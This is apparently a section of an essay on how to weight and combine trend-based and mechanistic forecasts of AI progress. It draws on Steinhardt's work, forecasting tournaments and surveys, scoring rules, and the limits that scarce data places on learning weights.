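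### Steinhardt's proposal to mix methods

In *Combining Forecasts*, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, recommends averaging forecasts from different methods whenever there are several ways to approach a question. In one of his examples, adding a new method helped more than improving the existing one. The question was whether a new autobiography would stay in the top three of a book ranking. Refining his calculation moved his forecast from 34% to 36%. A colleague considered how long autobiographies usually stay in the top three, gave a probability well above 50%, and turned out to be right.

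Steinhardt and Jagadeesan derive the inverse-variance rule in *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, but call it a bit too aggressive in practice because most errors are not independent. Steinhardt tends to use weights closer to 1/SD than to 1/SD². In the ECI example, 1/SD weights would give the trend 0.63 at six months and 0.45 at four years. He isn't confident in this adjustment, and notes that under some assumptions correlated errors call for even more weight on the more accurate forecast. This happens in the ECI example, where a correlation of 0.5 raises the trend's weight at six months from 0.75 to 0.94. Moving towards equal weights therefore makes more sense as protection against badly estimated SDs than as a correction for correlated errors.

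Steinhardt and Jagadeesan also explain how to combine intervals. Averaging the endpoints can give too narrow a range, especially if the intervals don't overlap. They recommend mixing the distributions in a linear pool, and give a shortcut that allows for lopsided intervals. For a central estimate μ and intervals from aᵢ to bᵢ, the combined interval runs from

μ − √(average of (μ − aᵢ)²) to μ + √(average of (bᵢ − μ)²).

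At four years, the ±1 SD interval is roughly 40 to 72 points for the trend and 67 to 93 for the mechanistic model. Averaging the endpoints gives 53.5 to 82.5. With μ at 68, the shortcut gives about 48 to 86, almost a third wider.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their AI forecasts, and uncertainty within each expert's forecast accounted for the other half. A forecaster who ignored the disagreement would get a standard deviation about 30% too small.

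Steinhardt has also published weights for different ways of thinking about future AI. *Anchor Weights for ML* gives current machine-learning systems a weight of 4, complex systems 3 and thought experiments 2, with much smaller weights for six others, such as evolution and the economy. Steinhardt thinks it is defensible to give either current systems or thought experiments twice the weight of the other, but not five times. A commenter objected that such weights mean little without a specific question, because future AI may resemble humans in some respects and not in others. Steinhardt agreed that specific disagreements are better, but thought the numbers were a quick way to find unstated disagreements.

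The ECI example supports the commenter. If the correlation is 0.5, the best weights for a single question range from 15 to 1 in favour of the trend at six months to more than 2 to 1 against it at four years, so a general preference for one method can't fit both horizons.

### What scored forecasts show

Steinhardt also ran one of the first contests in forecasting AI benchmarks. CeSIA says forecasters expected the best score on one test to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022. The actual score reached 68%, which they had considered extremely unlikely.

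The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved when the Institute scored them. The next table shows the probabilities participants gave to the AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
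| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared people with two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either algorithm. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that the median beat the trend algorithm. This comparison covered all 38 questions, including ones on energy and weapons. The algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, so the result is only weak evidence about trends in AI specifically.

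The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, got better forecasts for 2025 from a survey of 421 people. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecasts were nearly exact on two of five benchmarks, FrontierMath (40%, against a result of 40.7%) and RE-Bench. Their median forecast for OSWorld, a test of computer use, was too low (60%, against a result of 72.6%).

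Three of the benchmarks also appear in the trend forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues made in early 2025, which allows a rough comparison:

| Benchmark | Trend forecast for January 2026 | Survey median for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the trend and survey forecasts were wrong in the same direction by similar amounts, so no weighted average of them would have been close. On RE-Bench, the survey was far more accurate, but the trend forecast assumed a simpler software setup. These are only three results, and the survey measured human judgement, not a mechanistic model. The results still suggest that correlated errors are a practical problem.

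The survey was much further off on revenue than on any of the benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the miss came from an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold rather than the 3.4-fold the forecast implied.

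Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, which contained the result 70% to 87% of the time on the five benchmarks but only 58% of the time on revenue. This is a weak test of calibration because the respondents were all forecasting the same few outcomes, even though more than 100 people gave valid intervals for each question.

New evidence could also mislead the respondents. Shortly before the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast made before this was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it.

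Accuracy over one year did not show whose long-range views to trust. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that AI might naively seem on track for human-level machine intelligence in 2030, the survey respondents' median date, because the survey's benchmark forecasts were about right. But Epoch AI found that respondents who expected it after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy likewise had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. Giving a trend line a high weight in six-month forecasts might therefore not justify giving it a high weight in ten-year forecasts.

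None of these exercises scored a trend line and a mechanistic model on the same questions. Lifland and Kokotajlo came closest when they graded *AI 2027* and compared the growth in time horizons with a trajectory from their April 2025 model. They add that their newer model would have predicted growth between that trajectory and the faster one they had mistakenly published. But they built the newer model after seeing much of the data, so this is not a true forecast.

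### How forecasters could learn the weights

A direct comparison would need both methods to answer the same fixed-date questions, over and over. It could work like this:

1. Every three months, record each method's full distribution for the top ECI score 6, 12, 24 and 48 months ahead, and save the code and data.
2. Backtest both methods from earlier dates at the same lead times.
3. Score every forecast when its date arrives.
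4. Estimate how each method's errors grow with lead time and how closely they move together.
5. Calculate the weights from those estimates, but keep publishing the two forecasts separately.

Election forecasters have already solved some of the practical problems. FiftyPlusOne froze its code two weeks before launching its 2026 forecast and published its raw backtests. In each backtest, it trained the component models, the weights and the error model only on elections before the one being forecast, to avoid the mistake of using later information, which it calls "time-traveling".

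This mistake is easier to make with AI data. Today's ECI score for a 2024 model may depend on benchmarks that appeared in 2026, so a proper backtest has to recalculate the index using only the scores available at the time. It also has to use the compute estimates that researchers had then, not later corrections. For mechanistic models that depend on AI automating research, researchers may be able to backtest only the parts that predict compute and algorithmic progress.

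The scores should come from a proper scoring rule, one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe. For a number such as an ECI score, one option is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx.

F(x) is the forecast probability that the result will be at most x, y is the result, and the bracket equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a point forecast's score is the size of its error. If the result is 174, a normal forecast centred on 168 with an SD of 3 scores 4.4, while one centred on 172 with an SD of 7 scores 1.9. A forecast centred on 173 with an SD of 3 scores 0.8, so a narrow forecast scores well only when its centre is close to the result.

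Learning a separate weight for every lead time would take too much data. FiftyPlusOne describes the error at each geographic level, from the whole country down to a group of districts, with two numbers: its size on the eve of the election, and a growth rate that multiplies the square root of the days remaining. A forecaster could similarly describe each AI method with a level SD and a slope SD. Those four numbers and a correlation would determine the weight at any lead time, as in the ECI example. But AI errors may grow faster than election errors because they include an error in the slope.

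### Is there enough data to beat equal weights?

AI forecasters have the kind of short records for which Wang and colleagues recommend simple averages. Estimating a weight pays only if its standard error is smaller than the best weight's distance from one half. If the two methods' errors are independent, that standard error is roughly 2w(1 − w)/√n, where w is the best weight and n is the number of separate past periods. With the invented SDs for the ECI, this gives:

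| Lead time | SD with best weights | SD with equal weights | Separate periods needed | Complete periods since January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 year | 4.0 | 4.2 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 years | 6.0 | 6.0 | 21,000 | 1 |
| 4 years | 10.4 | 10.5 | 25 | 0 |

The objection is largely right for forecasts more than six months ahead. For four-year forecasts, forecasters would need a century of data to improve on equal weights, and the improvement would be tiny. For two-year forecasts, equal weights are almost perfect. Estimated weights look worthwhile only for six-month forecasts, though the formula is unreliable for such small samples. The seven periods would also be useful only if researchers could backtest the mechanistic model on all of them.

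More sophisticated statistics can't replace the missing data. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (Vassend, 2026) introduces a method that does as well as stacking or better in tests and works however the forecaster fitted the models, but it still has to learn from past results. Adding other series, such as revenue and time horizons, would help less than their number suggests, because a single advance can raise them all.

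A compromise is to start with equal weights and move away from them as evidence builds up. FiftyPlusOne treats a pollster's bias towards one party in a similar way. If it has n polls from a firm, it keeps n/(n + 5) of the measured bias and ignores the rest. Applied to weights, the rule would be

w = ½ + n/(n + 5) × (estimated weight − ½).

An estimate of 0.75 from seven periods would then give a weight of 0.65. The constant of 5 is a judgement, and a more sceptical forecaster would choose a larger one.

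### False precision and the case for a single hybrid

A weight of 0.40 can look like a measurement even when it is based on guesses. In the ECI example, changing the slope SD from 4 to 3 raises the trend's four-year weight to 0.54, and changing it to 6 lowers the weight to 0.24. Nobody has enough data to rule out either SD. But the blended gain only moves between 67 and 74 points, which is small compared with the pool's SD of about 19. The greater danger is reporting the narrow SD from multiplying the distributions, since it depends on the same guesses and on the errors being independent. Publishing the forecast under several plausible weights would make this uncertainty visible.

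Other forecasters would rather build one good hybrid than average two flawed models, because an average cannot represent some plausible futures. For example, growth might stay on trend until 2028 and then slow because compute growth slows. Averaging a model that always stays on trend with one in which growth is already slowing gives no weight to that path, whereas a hybrid can model the change directly. Yao and colleagues preferred a larger model to stacking for the same reason. Linzer's election model was also a hybrid, and its weight on polls rose without a preset schedule.

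This argument is convincing only if the hybrid is well calibrated, and checking that requires the same scarce data. A hybrid can also make it hard to see how much each source of evidence counts, as 538's first model of 2024 did. In AI, hybrids usually include judgements that can't be checked against past results, such as the coding uplift that Lifland and colleagues expect from an Automated Coder.

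Forecasters could include both a hybrid and a plain trend line as separate components of a weighted forecast, score them on the same fixed-date questions, and increase the hybrid's weight if it does better. They would need to measure carefully how correlated the two components' errors are, because a hybrid that uses the trend as an input will repeat some of the trend's errors.
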